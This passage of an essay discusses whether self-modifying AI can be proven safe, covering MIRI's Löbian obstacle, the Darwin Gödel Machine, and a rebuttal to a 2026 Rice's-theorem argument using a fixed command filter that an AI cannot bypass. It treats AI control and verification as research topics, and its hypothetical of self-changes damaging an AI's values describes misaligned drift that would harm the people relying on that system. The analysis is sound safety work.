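A participant in MIRI's workshops explained that the difficulty Löb's theorem raises concerns a long series of AIs in which each designs the next. Nobody had claimed that the theorem makes all programs impossible to analyse. The designers of the first AI can't examine the millionth, so they have to argue that it is safe because the one before it builds only safe AIs, and so on back to the first.

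Steinhardt had suggested letting an AI accept a change only if it comes with a proof of safety. He agreed that the AI couldn't justify a change just because its modified self would also act only on proofs, and wrote that the proof system had to establish more than that. The participant answered that MIRI's work started from requiring such proofs, and that the AI couldn't use Steinhardt's reason for trusting it as a reason to trust its own successor.

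Steinhardt wasn't convinced that he would reason that way. He also found it unintuitive that human reasoning would run into this obstacle, and he had not seen MIRI give concrete examples to motivate the work.

The participant agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into it, but doubted that such reasoning was reliable enough. If a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tried to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself, the participant thought, either some of the changes would damage its values, or it would realize that it couldn't be confident enough in the changes and would stop early.

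The numbers support this worry if the errors are independent. For a 99 per cent chance that a billion changes are all safe, each change can have only about a one in 100 billion chance of being harmful. Random testing alone would need about 300 billion trials without a failure to establish a rate that low, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tested its best agents on 200 tasks. Steinhardt had pointed out elsewhere that there are better ways to verify a property probabilistically than running many independent trials, but the participant couldn't see how they would apply to a distant descendant of today's AI.

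So far, Steinhardt seems to have been right about how people would build self-modifying systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 changes in a sandbox while researchers monitored it, and it didn't need a guarantee for each one. The case for proof depends on a system making a very large number of changes, each able to do lasting harm, and nobody has yet built a system like that.

Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly to a language model, because a language model isn't a proof system. It has no fixed axioms, and it may accept A and "if A, then B" but deny B. Löb's proof requires the model's beliefs to satisfy the derivability conditions, and they don't. A model can therefore say "my answers are usually right" without being forced to accept arbitrary claims. This removes only the logical obstacle. Someone still has to measure how often the model's answers are right, and the model may write or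 install programs that do decide by proof.

### A claim that nobody can certify a general AI for long

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify that a general AI will remain safe as it changes. The argument uses Rice's theorem from 1953, which applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others don't. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

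Gumbau Mezquita applies this to a rule that rewrites programs. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule will change it from safe to unsafe or the reverse. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour eventually stops changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

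The theorem is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because the theorem is about an algorithm that must handle every program, while a designer needs a proof for only one series of programs. In one counterexample, each program receives a number and should reply with a number, and a program is safe if it always replies eventually. The rule produces a new version that first works out the old version's reply to 0. If that reply is 0, the new version never replies to anything. Otherwise, it gives the old version's reply plus 1.

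This rule meets the theorem's conditions. For instance, it turns a program that always replies 0, which is safe, into one that never replies. But if we start with a program that always replies 1, the next version always replies 2, the one after that always replies 3, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, but a short proof by induction shows that every version is safe.

Programs built to be verified work in the same way. Suppose every command from the pumping station's AI has to pass through a fixed filter that prevents both valves from being opened at once. If no version of the AI can alter or bypass the filter, a designer can prove once that no version will ever open both, however the AI rewrites the rest of its code. Gumbau Mezquita counts restrictions like this as a sacrifice of generality. The AI does have to give up some changes that would have been safe, as Steinhardt also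 accepted, but it can still run any program behind the filter.

Two of the paper's other arguments apply to tests but not to proof checkers. The first shows that if a verifier looks only at a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs, some program will behave well on those inputs and badly elsewhere. This is a valid concern about benchmarks, but a proof can cover all inputs because it is about the program's code. The second is that only a general AI could supervise a general AI, so the supervisor would need a supervisor too. Lean's kernel is a counterexample, at least for mathematics. It can check a proof about a 3-SAT algorithm without searching for algorithms or proofs, because the AI has to supply the proof.

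The proof about the filter avoids Löb's theorem too, because it doesn't depend on whether anything the AI later proves is true. That changes if the designer lets the AI replace the filter whenever it proves the new one is safe. If those proofs use the AI's own axioms, the AI faces the Löbian obstacle again when it tries to approve this arrangement in advance.
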